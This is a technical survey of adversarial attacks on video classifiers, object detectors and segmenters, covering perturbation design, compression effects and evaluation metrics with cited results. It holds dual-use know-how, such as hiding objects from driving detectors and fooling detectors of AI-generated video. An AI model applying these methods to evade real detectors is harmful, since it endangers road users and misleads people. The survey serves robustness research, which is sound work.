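Some systems skip most of a video's frames. Tests in *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* (2017) suggested that Google's video labelling service used only the first frame of every second. At 25 frames per second, that would be frames 1, 26 and 51 of the example, and either of the table's partial perturbations would reach just one of them. Attackers could change the sampled frames to make the service label content that a viewer of the full video would hardly see.

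### The clip-boundary effect

Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, measured how much a frame's perturbation depends on the frame's position in the clip. They attacked C3D on the UCF101 test videos. C3D takes 16 frames at a time, so a frame can occupy any of 16 positions, depending on where the clip starts. For each position, they recomputed the frame's perturbation with the iterative fast gradient sign method. They then scaled the perturbations to length 1 and took the inner product of each pair as their correlation, which is 1 for identical perturbations and 0 for unrelated ones.

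The correlation between positions 5 and 9, averaged over frames and videos, was 0.39. Correlations between different positions were at most 0.47, and the lowest was 0.17, between positions 3 and 16. The table compares position 5 with some later positions.

| Other position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with position 5 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

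The correlation falls with distance, but not steadily. Moving the frame by two positions changes its perturbation slightly less than moving it by one, and moving it by four changes it less than moving it by three. C3D's pooling layers are a likely reason. The second layer merges frames in pairs, so a frame keeps its place within a pair only when it moves by an even number of positions.

A misplaced perturbation can still be effective if its correlation with the correct one is 0.39. If every value were at +ε or −ε, the two perturbations would have the same sign at about 70% of the values. In a linear model with weights of equal size, the misplaced one would then have 39% of the effect of the correct one. At a budget of 8/255, this equals the effect of a correctly placed perturbation of about 3/255, which is enough to fool many undefended classifiers.

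Li and colleagues also computed a perturbation for one clip and tested it on clips that started later. The attack's success rate fell as the offset grew, then rose again towards the end of the window. It recovered because the 16-frame perturbation repeats throughout the video, so starting 15 frames late is the same as starting one frame before the next repetition.

### Circular and shared perturbations

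An attacker who alters a live stream cannot know where the classifier's clips will begin. If the attacker repeats patterns 1 to 16 and a clip starts three frames late, the model receives patterns 4 to 16 followed by 1 to 3. Li and colleagues therefore designed a circular perturbation, which has to work in every such rotation. In simplified form, the attacker looks for patterns p that maximise

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{o=0}^{15} L\big(f(X + \mathrm{roll}(p, o)),\, y\big)$$

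where roll(p, o) moves the last o patterns to the front. Li and colleagues trained a neural network to generate p instead of using PGD, and limited each change to 10 on the 0–255 scale. Their perturbations are universal but aim to change the label of only one chosen action, and a second term in the loss keeps the labels of other actions correct.

The table gives the share of clips of the chosen action that C3D misclassified. The first two columns of results are averages over all possible offsets. Jester is a dataset of hand gestures.

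| Chosen action | Dataset | Ordinary universal | Circular | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick | UCF101 | 68.3% | 84% | 87.6% |
| Sliding hand right | Jester | 52.4% | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Shaking hands | Jester | 57.8% | 79.0% | 70.9% |

With no offset, the ordinary perturbation fooled C3D on 84.5% of the lipstick clips, so misalignment cost it about 16 percentage points on average. The circular one lost almost nothing. (Li and colleagues give its lipstick result as 84% in one place and 87.5% in another, but either figure is far above 68.3%.)

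A shared perturbation is the simplest kind of circular perturbation, because rotating 16 identical patterns changes nothing. It did as well as the full circular perturbation on the first two actions but worse on shaking hands. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because recognising that gesture depends on motion, which a constant pattern is poorly suited to disrupt. A shared pattern may be too weak for other models. In *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026) attacked the encoders that video generators use to compress their input and found that repeating a single pattern did not disrupt them enough.

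### Voting over clips and crops

Many systems label a video by averaging the predictions for K views, where each view is a particular choice of frames and crop. If s_k extracts view k from the video V, and p gives the model's label probabilities, the averaged prediction is

$$\bar{p}(V) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p\big(s_k(V)\big)$$

To attack this prediction, the attacker gives δ the shape of the whole video and solves

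$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(\bar{p}(V+\delta),\, y\big)$$

PGD works as before. If a pixel appears in several views, its gradient is the sum of their contributions. A pixel outside every view has a gradient of zero, so the attack does not change it.

Attacking one clip of a video but scoring the model on many overstates its robustness. Suppose a model with two classes averages its predictions over ten separate clips and gives the true class a probability of 0.9 in each. An attacker who drives this probability to zero in one clip lowers the average only to 0.81. The predicted label changes only when the attacker has done this to five clips, which lowers the average to 0.45. A researcher who perturbs one clip per video would therefore report perfect robustness, even though PGD can fool the model on every clip and the L-infinity budget allows the attacker to change all ten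 by the full ε.

An attack that stops as soon as the model misclassifies each clip may not change the video's label. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.35 in each of three clips and gives the remaining 0.65 to a different wrong class each time. It misclassifies all three clips, but when the probabilities are averaged, the true class still has 0.35 and each wrong class has only about 0.22, so the video keeps its correct label.

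Cross-entropy on the averaged probabilities does not fully solve the problem. The loss is −log p̄_y, so for a pixel that appears only in view k,

$$\nabla L = -\frac{1}{K\,\bar{p}_y}\,\nabla p_y\big(s_k(V+\delta)\big)$$

The factor in front has the same sign and size for every pixel, and PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so each step is the same as in an attack on view k alone. The joint attack detects when the vote has changed, but it does not steer the views towards a common wrong label. A loss equal to the highest averaged probability among the wrong classes minus p̄_y does steer them, because it raises the same wrong class in every view.

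Inkawhich and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 74.01% on single clips from UCF101, and they warn that it is not comparable with the video-level figures in related papers. They reduced the videos' frame rate to 12 frames per second, so each 11-frame clip covers less than a second, while the videos last 7.2 seconds on average.

Spatial crops raise the same issue. C3D's software shrinks each frame to 128 × 171 pixels, and the central 112 × 112 crop covers 57% of that area. If an attacker perturbs only the central crop and the system also scores a crop from the top left corner, the perturbation covers about 69% of that crop.

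Averaging across frames can substantially reduce the effect of perturbations that alter only a few of them. In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that label video as real or AI-generated. Their own model, Tau-Anchor, turns each of 11 frames into a vector and averages the vectors. On one set of generated clips, PGD with a budget of 32/255 changed the label of 3% of clips when it altered one frame, 8% when it altered three, and 100% when it altered all 11. Cakiroglu and colleagues say that averaging probably explains the low rates, since it dilutes a change to a few frames. Tau-Anchor's training on perturbed frames probably also contributed, by limiting how far one frame's vector can move.

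### Attacking a random choice of frames

If the system samples frames at random, the attacker can maximise the expected loss over its possible choices:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[L\big(f(s(V+\delta)),\, y\big)\big]$$

Here, s is one random choice of frames and crop. At each step, the attacker draws several values of s, averages the resulting gradients and updates δ. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation, and it can include any random step before the classifier, such as a defence that shuffles the frames.

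Huang and colleagues used PGD on a 25-frame video to disrupt the encoder of a video generator. The perturbation had a strong effect on the full video but lost most of it when they cut the video to its last nine frames. They then optimised a repeating perturbation over windows with random starting points, drawn from several videos of the same person, so that it did not depend on one particular sequence. Similarly, *Just One Moment* makes a single-frame pattern work at different positions by adding up the gradients for all of them.

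A high expected loss can hide many failed attacks. Suppose a system chooses at random between two clips, and the attack leaves the true class with a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.001 in the other. The losses are 0.11 and 6.91, with an average of 3.51, which looks like a strong attack. But the model still classifies the first clip correctly, so the attack fails half the time. If the system instead averages both clips, the true class has a probability of 0.45 and the loss is 0.80. Researchers therefore need to measure success using the system's own decision rule, and on random choices the attack did not use, because the perturbation may fit only the choices drawn during the attack. *VCR-Bench* avoids the issue by fixing the frames in advance.

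### From a tensor to a video file

Most PGD experiments change the preprocessed tensor that enters the network. A real attacker usually has to supply a file that produces that tensor after decoding, resizing and cropping. For many tensors within the perturbation budget, no such file exists. Attacking the tensor directly can therefore overstate the threat, even if it is the right way to test the network on its own.

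The first obstacle is rounding. PGD often changes pixels by fractions of a level, which an ordinary 8-bit video cannot store. Saving the video rounds a change of 0.4 levels to 0 and a change of 7.6 to 8. If the budget is a whole number of levels, rounding cannot push a change past it, but with a budget of 2.5/255, rounding up could produce a change of 3. An attack with a budget below 0.5/255 disappears.

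Rounding rarely protects an undefended model at the usual budgets. Cakiroglu and colleagues estimated the smallest change that would fool STREAM, a detector that reads the compressed video data. The median for generated clips was 0.08 levels, far too small to store in an 8-bit file. But when they allowed a change of one level, the attack succeeded on every clip they tested. They counted an attack as successful only if the saved 8-bit clip received the wrong label, which excludes attacks that rounding undoes. During PGD, they checked this every ten steps.

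Resizing restricts the attacker more, because neighbouring pixels in the small frame can depend on the same pixels in the large one. Suppose two output pixels are a = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and b = (x₂ + x₃)/2. An attacker who could change a and b directly by up to ε each could change their difference by 2ε. An attacker who can only change x₁, x₂ and x₃ by up to ε each can change that difference by at most ε, because x₂ affects a and b equally. The fine, alternating part of the perturbation therefore loses half its strength, while a uniform change passes through in full.

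Common resizing methods are differentiable, so an attacker can include them in the model and run PGD on the original pixels. *Protecting Your Video Content* (2025) did this for an attack that disrupts automatic captions. It assumed that someone would shrink the video from 224 × 224 to 112 × 112 pixels for storage, added shrinking and enlarging to the attack, and reports that the attack remained effective. The paper also found that its perturbations survived conversion to another file format with the FFV1 codec. But FFV1 is lossless, so this is weak evidence that they would survive the lossy compression used for most online video.

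### Lossy compression

Codecs such as H.264 save space by predicting most frames from others. The encoder divides a frame into blocks, looks for a similar block in another frame, and stores the displacement and the remaining difference. Before storing the difference, it converts it into coefficients for coarse and fine patterns and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size. This rounding, called quantisation, discards detail and usually affects fine patterns most.

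Quantisation can remove a perturbation or enlarge it, depending on the content of the video as well as the perturbation. With a quantisation step of 10, if an attacker adds 3 to a coefficient of 11, it becomes 14. Both values round to 10, so the change disappears. If the coefficient was 14, it becomes 17, and the two values round to 10 and 20, so the change grows from 3 to 10.

Rounding and block matching also leave PGD without a useful gradient, since a tiny change to a pixel normally changes neither result. According to *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026), no compact differentiable formula reproduces a codec of this kind. An attacker can use a differentiable approximation of the codec, or run the real codec and search with a black-box attack. Neural codecs are easier to attack because gradients can pass through them. *NetFlick* computes its classification loss on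 video that such a codec has compressed and decoded.

*Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* predicted in 2017 that lossy compression would probably filter out adversarial noise. Kinfu and Vidal later tested compression as a defence against the five restricted attacks described earlier, using the implementation in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The table gives the accuracy of their otherwise undefended network with and without compression, on the same 100 videos and again averaged over three settings of each attack.

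| Attack | Without compression | With compression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Frame saliency, one-shot | 0.0% | 48.6% |
| Frame saliency, one frame at a time | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Frame border | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Masked PGD | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Flickering | 42.3% | 40.3% |

Compression restored about half the accuracy under the two frame-saliency attacks but none under masked PGD. One plausible reason is that the saliency attacks take only one gradient step per frame, while masked PGD and the frame-border attack take many. More steps can raise the loss well beyond the point where the label changes, so the attack still works after compression weakens it. The flickering result is easier to explain, because a uniform change of colour contains no fine detail for the codec to discard.

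More recently, Cakiroglu and colleagues took saved 8-bit clips whose perturbations had fooled a detector and encoded them again with H.264 at its default quality. In a harsher test, they reduced the clips to a height of 360 pixels, compressed them more strongly and enlarged them again, as a video platform might. The table gives the share of these attacks that still worked.

| Detector | Error caused by the attack | After default H.264 | After 360-pixel version |
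|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Generated clip labelled real | 74% | 45% |
| STREAM | Real clip labelled generated | 53% | 20% |
| Tau-Anchor | Generated clip labelled real | 84% | 14% |

Default compression evidently does not filter out most of these perturbations, though compression itself causes some of the errors that make them appear to survive. In the control test, 19% of the clean versions of the generated clips used against STREAM also changed label after default encoding, compared with only 1% for the real clips.

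The 360-pixel version removed far more attacks, especially those against Tau-Anchor. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025) also found that reducing the frame size weakened its attack more than stronger compression did. This agrees with the resizing example, where averaging neighbouring pixels halved the fine part of the perturbation.

These survival rates apply to perturbations computed without accounting for the later encoding. Cakiroglu and colleagues also ran Square Attack through the 360-pixel conversion, so that the search used the detector's score for the final clip. At 4/255, the attack made STREAM label 38% of real clips as generated. It caused no errors in Tau-Anchor beyond those from the conversion alone. The search was limited to 1,000 queries per budget, used no gradients, and covered at most 40 clips of each kind, so a stronger attack might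 find errors it missed.

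## Attacks on video detectors and segmenters

A classifier gives a clip one label, but a detector outputs a list of labelled boxes for every frame, and a segmenter outputs a mask of the pixels that belong to an object. PGD works on detectors and segmenters with a suitable loss. The attacker must choose which kind of error to cause, and the damage is harder to measure because the model may fail in some frames but not in others.

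### Hiding, inventing and relabelling objects

The object detector YOLOv3 first proposes many candidate boxes. For each candidate i, it predicts a position, a size, a probability for every class, and an objectness score q_i between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object. The software then discards candidates with low confidence. Where several boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the most confident one. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, attack the detector through its training loss, which in simplified form is

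$$L(x, O) = -\sum_{i \in O}\log q_i \;-\; \lambda\sum_{i \notin O}\log(1-q_i) \;+\; L_{\text{box}} \;+\; L_{\text{class}}$$

O is the set of objects that the detector should find. The first sum covers the candidates responsible for those objects, and the second, weighted by a fixed λ, covers the empty candidates. L_box penalises errors in position and size, and L_class penalises wrong labels. The attacker keeps the model fixed, replaces O with another set O\*, and changes the pixels to raise or lower the loss.

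| Goal | Set O\* | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Hide all objects | Empty | Lower the loss |
| Invent objects | The detector's own predictions on the clean image | Raise the loss |
| Change labels | The same boxes with wrong labels | Lower the loss |

If O\* is empty, every candidate falls in the second sum, so lowering the loss pushes all the objectness scores towards zero. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) uses only the objectness part of the loss for this goal, because the objectness score largely determines whether the detector reports an object. An attacker can also hide a single pedestrian by deleting only that pedestrian from O\*. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) describes such attacks as editing the ground truth. The attacker can instead edit the model's own predictions, which requires no human labels.

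Raising the loss could make the detector miss real objects or invent false ones, but invention is more likely when most candidates are empty. Suppose a detector has 1,000 candidates. Three hold objects and score 0.95, and the other 997 are empty and score 0.01. For a candidate with score q, the derivative of the loss with respect to the raw score, before it is converted to a probability, has size 1 − q if the candidate holds an object and λq if it is empty, where λ is the weight on the loss from empty candidates. With λ = 1, these sizes add up to 0.15 for the objects and 9.97 for the empty candidates, so at the start the attacker can raise the loss far more by inventing objects than by hiding them.

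### Mean average precision under attack

Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box typically counts as correct if it has the right label and its intersection over union (IoU) with a real object's box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold admits more boxes, which can raise recall but often lowers precision. Average precision (AP) averages precision over all levels of recall, and mAP averages AP over all classes. A common version of AP uses, for each level of recall, the best precision at that level or any higher one.

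The table applies this version to an invented test set with ten objects of one class. Without an attack, the detector finds all ten and makes no errors.

| Effect of the attack | Real objects found | AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% |
| Hides five objects | 5 | 50% |
| Adds ten false boxes, all more confident than the real ones | 10 | 50% |
| Adds ten false boxes, all less confident than the real ones | 10 | 100% |

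A 50-point fall in mAP can mean that half the objects disappeared or that none did, and an attack that fills the image with false boxes may not lower AP at all. An attack success rate, unlike mAP, counts the objects or images on which the attack worked. Chow and colleagues' results show the ambiguity of mAP. They tested their attacks on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes, using ten steps and a budget of 0.031 on the 0–1 scale, or about 8/255. On one version of YOLOv3, hiding objects lowered mAP from 83.43% to 0.31%, and adding false detections lowered it to 1.41%. The scores are almost the same, although the first attack mainly reduces recall and the second mainly reduces precision.

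Some papers treat a fall in mAP as a success rate. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (Wei, Liang and colleagues, 2018) defines an attack on an object as successful if the detector had found the object and now gives it the wrong label or a box with an IoU below 0.5, but the "fooling rate" it reports is the fall in mAP. On ImageNet VID, a video dataset with 30 object classes, the attack lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 0.43 to 0.03 and that of SSD300 from 0.50 to 0.06. SSD300 had the larger absolute fall (0.44 vs 0.40), but Faster R-CNN lost a larger share of its score (93% vs 88%). Neither the absolute nor the relative fall gives the number of objects that the attack hid or relabelled.

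### Detectors that process each frame separately

Wei, Liang and colleagues ran image detectors on every frame of the video. For such a detector, the loss of a clip is a sum of separate terms:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} L\big(f(x_t+\delta_t),\, O_t\big)$$

When a detector processes each frame separately, the gradient at frame t depends only on that frame, so attacking a clip of T frames amounts to T separate image attacks. Changes to different frames cannot reinforce one another as they do in a video classifier, and the detector cannot use a clean frame to correct its output on a perturbed one.

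Computing a separate perturbation for each frame is too slow for live video. Chow and colleagues needed 0.37 seconds to hide the objects in one image, while a camera running at 25 frames per second leaves 0.04 seconds per frame. Their universal perturbation, which can be reused on every frame, took eight hours to compute beforehand but only 0.00136 seconds to apply.

*Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* avoids the delay by using one pattern for all the frames of a video. It attacks Mask R-CNN, which outputs boxes and masks for each frame separately. The paper calls the pattern universal, but computes it from the frames of a single scene, so it may not work on other videos. The attack penalises the pattern's nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the matrix of pixel changes, instead of setting an L-infinity budget. This favours patterns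 with a simple structure, such as broad stripes, which mostly alter the background. The method assumes a fixed camera.

The paper reports the number of boxes in the attacked video divided by the number in the clean one, rather than mAP. On PETS 2009, a set of surveillance videos, this ratio was 0.06 for the new attack and 0.63 for the best of three versions of PGD that search for similarly structured patterns. The new attack's patterns also had a smaller mean nuclear norm (41.3 against 60.3). These results favour the new attack by its own measure of size, but they do not compare it with ordinary PGD at 8/255. The ratio also misses some errors, because an attack that removes five of ten boxes and adds five elsewhere scores 1, the same as no attack. The paper therefore sums the IoU of every clean box with every attacked box in a frame and averages the sums over all frames. This score can exceed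 1 and depends on the number of objects in the scene, so it is hard to compare between videos.

### A detector that combines four frames

Other video detectors combine information from several frames. Wei, Liang and colleagues expected these detectors to fail too, because such detectors build on image detectors, but did not test this. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* (Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues, 2022) attacks one that takes four frames and predicts boxes for the last. A separate 2D convolutional network processes each frame, and 3D layers then merge the results. Clean earlier frames might protect such a detector from a perturbed frame, or they might give the attacker more to exploit.

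Pavlitskaya and colleagues computed universal noise for two driving video datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, using 100 passes through the training data for each. Their version of PGD applies the gradient itself instead of its sign, because they wanted influential pixels to change more than unimportant ones. It updates the noise with the Adam optimiser, which partly undoes this effect by dividing each update by the recent size of that pixel's gradient. A pixel with a small but steady gradient can therefore change almost as much as one with a large gradient.

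The first attack maximised the detector's loss, as in an untargeted attack on a classifier. The noise made the detector report objects that did not exist but left many real ones visible, as expected from the calculation with 1,000 candidates. The second attack therefore lowered the loss for a target containing no objects, which hid the real ones. The table gives the results of the second attack, as AP for models that detect only cars and mAP for those that also detect pedestrians. The models marked "trained" had adversarial training, with perturbations from five PGD steps added to their training data.

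| Dataset and classes | Model | Clean | ε = 5/255 | ε = 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars | Undefended | 74.82% | 34.73% | 2.08% |
| KITTI, cars | Trained at 5/255 | 62.77% | 61.52% | 61.75% |
| KITTI, cars | Trained at 10/255 | 53.24% | 53.24% | 53.07% |
| KITTI, cars and pedestrians | Undefended | 50.93% | 34.49% | 4.43% |
| nuScenes, cars | Undefended | 73.20% | 9.03% | 0.15% |
| nuScenes, cars | Trained at 5/255 | 72.24% | 71.85% | 68.19% |
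| nuScenes, cars and pedestrians | Undefended | 27.55% | 0.74% | 0.16% |

Combining frames does not protect an undefended detector at 10/255. At 5/255, the noise did much more damage on nuScenes than on KITTI. One possible reason is that Pavlitskaya and colleagues computed the nuScenes noise from 26,030 sequences and the KITTI noise from only 3,689. If the batch sizes were equal, 100 passes over the data would also have given the nuScenes noise about seven times as many updates.

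Adversarial training at 5/255 nearly removed the effect of the noise on KITTI, but it lowered AP on clean images by 12 points. On nuScenes, it lowered clean AP by only one point. The KITTI model scored slightly higher at 10/255 than at 5/255, so the search at the larger budget must have failed to find a perturbation at least as damaging as the one found at 5/255.

### How much of the input the attacker must change

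Pavlitskaya and colleagues also attacked the undefended KITTI car detector by perturbing only some of the four frames, with a budget of 10/255. They tried both noise computed by attacking all four frames but added only to the chosen ones, and noise computed specifically for the chosen frames.

Changing only the oldest frame had the least effect, lowering AP from 74.82% to 70.68% with the first kind of noise and to 58.46% with the second. The most damaging frames to change were those just before the current one. Changing only the current frame was much less effective, even though the detector predicts boxes for that frame. The detector evidently relies heavily on recent frames, so an attacker can hide a car from it without changing the current frame.

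The best attack on only some of the four frames reduced AP to 2.74%, close to the 2.08% reached by attacking all four. Noise computed specifically for the chosen frames was always more effective than noise taken from the four-frame attack. This is consistent with a joint loss coupling the frames, because noise computed for all four may partly depend on changes to frames that the partial attack leaves clean.

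Pavlitskaya and colleagues conclude that a longer history also makes the detector more robust. As evidence, they report that AP on clean nuScenes images rises from 52.18% with two frames to 63.12% with three and 73.20% with four. They say that the attack weakens accordingly but give no AP under attack for the models with shorter histories. The figures therefore show that a longer history makes the detector more accurate on clean images, but not that it reduces the AP lost under attack.

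### Universal noise and noise for one clip

Resistance to a universal perturbation is weak evidence of robustness. At the same budget, the best perturbation for each clip does at least as much damage, because the attacker could always use the universal one. In Chow and colleagues' tests on PASCAL VOC, universal noise reduced the mAP of the detector YOLOv3 to 14.16%, while noise computed for each image reduced it to 0.31%. The gap was larger for SSD512, another detector, at 46.17% compared with 9.90%.

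Pavlitskaya and colleagues checked their adversarially trained detectors in the same way, computing noise for one nuScenes sequence with 1,000 steps at 5/255. The noise hid every object from the trained model. One sequence cannot show how often this would happen, but it does show that the AP scores of 61.52% on KITTI and 71.85% on nuScenes are not scores under the worst noise within 5/255. They measure robustness to a single pattern prepared in advance for all scenes, which Pavlitskaya and colleagues consider a much more feasible attack in practice than noise computed for each sequence.

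### Segmenters with a memory

In video object segmentation, a user marks an object in the first frame with a point, a box or a mask, and the model tracks it through the video. Recent models such as SAM2 and its successor SAM3 store features from earlier frames in a memory bank and use them to process each new frame. The first frame's features stay in the memory bank permanently.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Vanish into Thin Air* that this design weakened existing attacks. At 10/255, the DarkSAM attack reduced the score of SAM, the original model for still images, by 98.25% of its clean value, but reduced SAM2's by only 22.26%. Perturbing one random frame in the middle of a video also had little effect, because the model still had clean features in memory. Zhou and colleagues therefore computed a universal pattern and added it to every frame. Their loss makes the object resemble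 the background, moves each frame's features away from their clean values, and drives the features of successive frames apart. On the DAVIS dataset, with a point marking the object, the attack lowered the smallest SAM2 model's mean IoU to 42.47%, compared with 53.60% for a universal version of PGD.

They also tested perturbations computed for individual videos, but with a budget of 8/255 instead of the universal attack's 10/255. On video, the universal attack gave a lower mean IoU in four of the six combinations of model and prompt. This does not show that universal attacks are stronger, because their budget was larger and the search on individual videos may have been poor.

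Shen, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, argue that earlier attacks aimed at the wrong quantity. An attack can make the predicted mask empty in the first frame, but the model builds its memory from the soft values behind the mask, which may still contain traces of the object. Their attack, AUV, therefore pushes the first frame's memory features towards those of an empty scene. For later frames, it flattens the features A_t that the model obtains by combining frame t with its memory:

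$$L_{\text{prop}}^{(t)} = \frac{1}{hwc}\sum_{x,y}\big\|A_t(x,y)-\mu_t\big\|_2^2$$

Here h and w are the height and width of the feature map, c is its number of channels, and μ_t is its average over all positions. Lowering this loss makes the features alike everywhere, so the object no longer stands out.

AUV adds the same universal pattern to every frame, with a budget of 10/255. The usual score, J&F, averages the IoU of the masks and a measure of how well their boundaries match. On DAVIS, when a mask identified the object, AUV lowered SAM3's J&F from 92.2 to 8.4. A universal version of PGD lowered it to 65.5, and Zhou and colleagues' attack to 55.4. None of these attacks computes a separate perturbation for each video, so the comparison does not show how well SAM3 would withstand clip-wide PGD.

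The pattern also worked when Shen and colleagues added it only to the first frame, lowering J&F to 23.3. One perturbed frame can therefore degrade segmentation in the rest of a video if the attack corrupts the memory directly. Earlier single-frame attacks on SAM2 may have been weak more because of their losses or their choice of a middle frame than because the memory protected the model.

Perturbing more frames did not always strengthen the attack. When Shen and colleagues added a pattern trained only on later frames to those frames, the model's J&F was 13.6, but it was 28.9 when they added the pattern to the first frame as well. Perhaps the common pattern made the first frame's features more like those of the later frames, which helped the model match them.

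A smaller budget usually weakened AUV. On DAVIS, J&F was 12.3 at 8/255, 18.1 at 6/255 and 55.6 at 4/255. But on MOSEv2, a dataset of crowded and difficult scenes, J&F was lower at 4/255 (21.0) than at 10/255 (24.6). As with the KITTI detector, the search at the larger budget failed to find a more effective perturbation within that budget.

### When a failure begins and how long it lasts

Both mAP and J&F treat the frames of a video as separate images, so the order of the errors doesn't affect the score. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) note in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* that a detector that misses an object for the first half of its appearance can have the same mAP as one that misses it in every other frame. A car using the first detector may find a pedestrian too late, whereas software that links detections over time could fill the second detector's gaps.

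The delay is the number of frames between an object's appearance and its first detection. A detector could avoid any delay by reporting boxes everywhere, so the measure also needs a limit on false alarms. *CaTDet* (2018) compares detectors at equal precision. But Mao and colleagues show that more confident detections late in a video can then reduce the measured delay, because they raise precision and permit a lower threshold. They instead fix r, the number of false boxes per real object, and combine the results for six values of r from 0.1 to 3.2:

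$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{1}{\bar{p}} - 1 \qquad \text{with} \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{r}\frac{1}{D_r+1}$$

D_r is the mean delay at each value of r, with delays over 30 frames counted as 30. When Mao and colleagues deleted the first five detections of every object from a detector's output, mAP fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, but the average delay AD rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. An attack with the same effect would look harmless if only mAP were reported. AD would also rise if an attack made the detector report objects that weren't there, because the extra false boxes force a stricter threshold, which delays the detection of real objects.

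Shen and colleagues introduce similar measures for segmentation. They consider only valid frames, those with a clean score above 0.3, and call a frame collapsed if the attack at least halves its score. Latency is the position of the first collapsed frame among the valid frames, divided by the number of valid frames, or 1 if no frame collapses. Coverage is the share of valid frames that collapse. An invented video shows what each measure adds. It has 100 valid frames, with a score of 90 in each normal frame and 10 in each collapsed one.

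| Collapsed frames | Mean score | Latency | Coverage | Longest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 50 | 1% | 50% | 50 frames |
| 51 to 100 | 50 | 51% | 50% | 50 frames |
| 1, 3, 5, …, 99 | 50 | 1% | 50% | 1 frame |

Latency distinguishes the second case from the other two, but neither latency nor coverage distinguishes the first from the third. The length of the longest failure would, because at 25 frames per second the model loses the object for two seconds in the first case and for only 0.04 seconds at a time in the third.

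The next table shows Shen and colleagues' results for SAM3 on DAVIS, using a mask to mark the object. SegPGD is a variant of PGD for segmentation. The last column shows the coverage when the attack begins at frame 20 instead of the first frame.

| Attack | J&F | Latency | Coverage | Coverage from frame 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 65.5 | 61.3% | 28.3% | 34.0% |
| SegPGD | 59.4 | 53.7% | 36.5% | 45.7% |
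| Zhou and colleagues | 55.4 | 52.5% | 35.9% | 43.6% |
| AUV | 8.4 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 88.1% |

AUV makes the model fail almost immediately and usually keeps it from recovering. It works nearly as well when it starts at frame 20, after the model has stored clean features. Zhou and colleagues' attack gives a lower J&F than SegPGD but makes segmentation collapse on slightly fewer frames, so it is stronger by average score and slightly weaker by coverage.

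PGD's average latency of 61.3% could mean that the model typically loses the object about three-fifths of the way through a video. It could also mean that the model loses the object immediately in some videos and never in others, because each video without a collapse counts as 100% in the average. Separately reporting the share of videos with no collapsed frame would distinguish the two cases.

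## Attacks without the target model's gradients

White-box PGD requires the target's weights, which the developers of many commercial models do not release. Without them, an evaluator can use a transfer attack or a query attack. A transfer attack runs PGD on a surrogate, a model whose gradients the evaluator can compute, and then tests the perturbed videos on the target. A query attack sends many altered versions of a video to the target and uses the outputs to work out which changes make the attack more effective. The success rate depends on the choice of surrogate or the number of queries, as well as on the target's robustness.

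### Why a perturbation may not transfer

The earlier linear example shows how much the surrogate matters. The target's weights are (3, −1) in frame 1 and (−2, 2) in frame 2, and its clean margin is 0.1. The attacker uses the signs of the surrogate's weights to change each pixel by ε = 8/255 in the direction that lowers the surrogate's margin.

| Surrogate's weights | Effect on the target's margin | New margin | Target errs? |
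|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) and (−2, 2), same as the target | −8ε | −0.151 | Yes |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | −4ε | −0.025 | Yes |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | −2ε | 0.037 | No |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | +2ε | 0.163 | No |

The last surrogate matches the target so poorly that its perturbation pushes the target further towards the correct answer. An evaluator who used only that surrogate might call the target robust, although a white-box attack succeeds at 4/255. A successful transfer is easier to interpret, because any perturbation that stays within the budget and changes a correct answer into an error produces an adversarial example for the target, no matter which model the attacker used to find it.

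In *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, a universal perturbation generated from a SlowFast-101 network trained on UCF101 fooled a SlowFast-101 trained on Kinetics-400 on 98.59% of videos. It fooled the shallower SlowFast-50 on 76.12%, but four networks of other designs on only 46% to 50%. These rates may overstate the damage, because the paper counts any misclassified perturbed video as a success and the Kinetics networks already misclassify about 30% of clean videos.

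### From image models to video models

Wei and colleagues showed in 2021 that the surrogate need not be a video model. Their attack passes each frame x_t through an image classifier, takes the features g from a middle layer, and makes the perturbed frame's features as different as possible from the clean ones:

$$\min_{\|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \cos\big(g(x_t+\delta_t),\, g(x_t)\big)$$

The attack needs no action labels, but it works frame by frame, so it cannot use motion. It relies on image and video networks computing similar features in their early and middle layers. The table gives its success rates at 16/255 against two video networks, TPN-101 and the non-local network NL-101.

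| Surrogate | TPN-101, UCF101 | NL-101, UCF101 | TPN-101, Kinetics-400 | NL-101, Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
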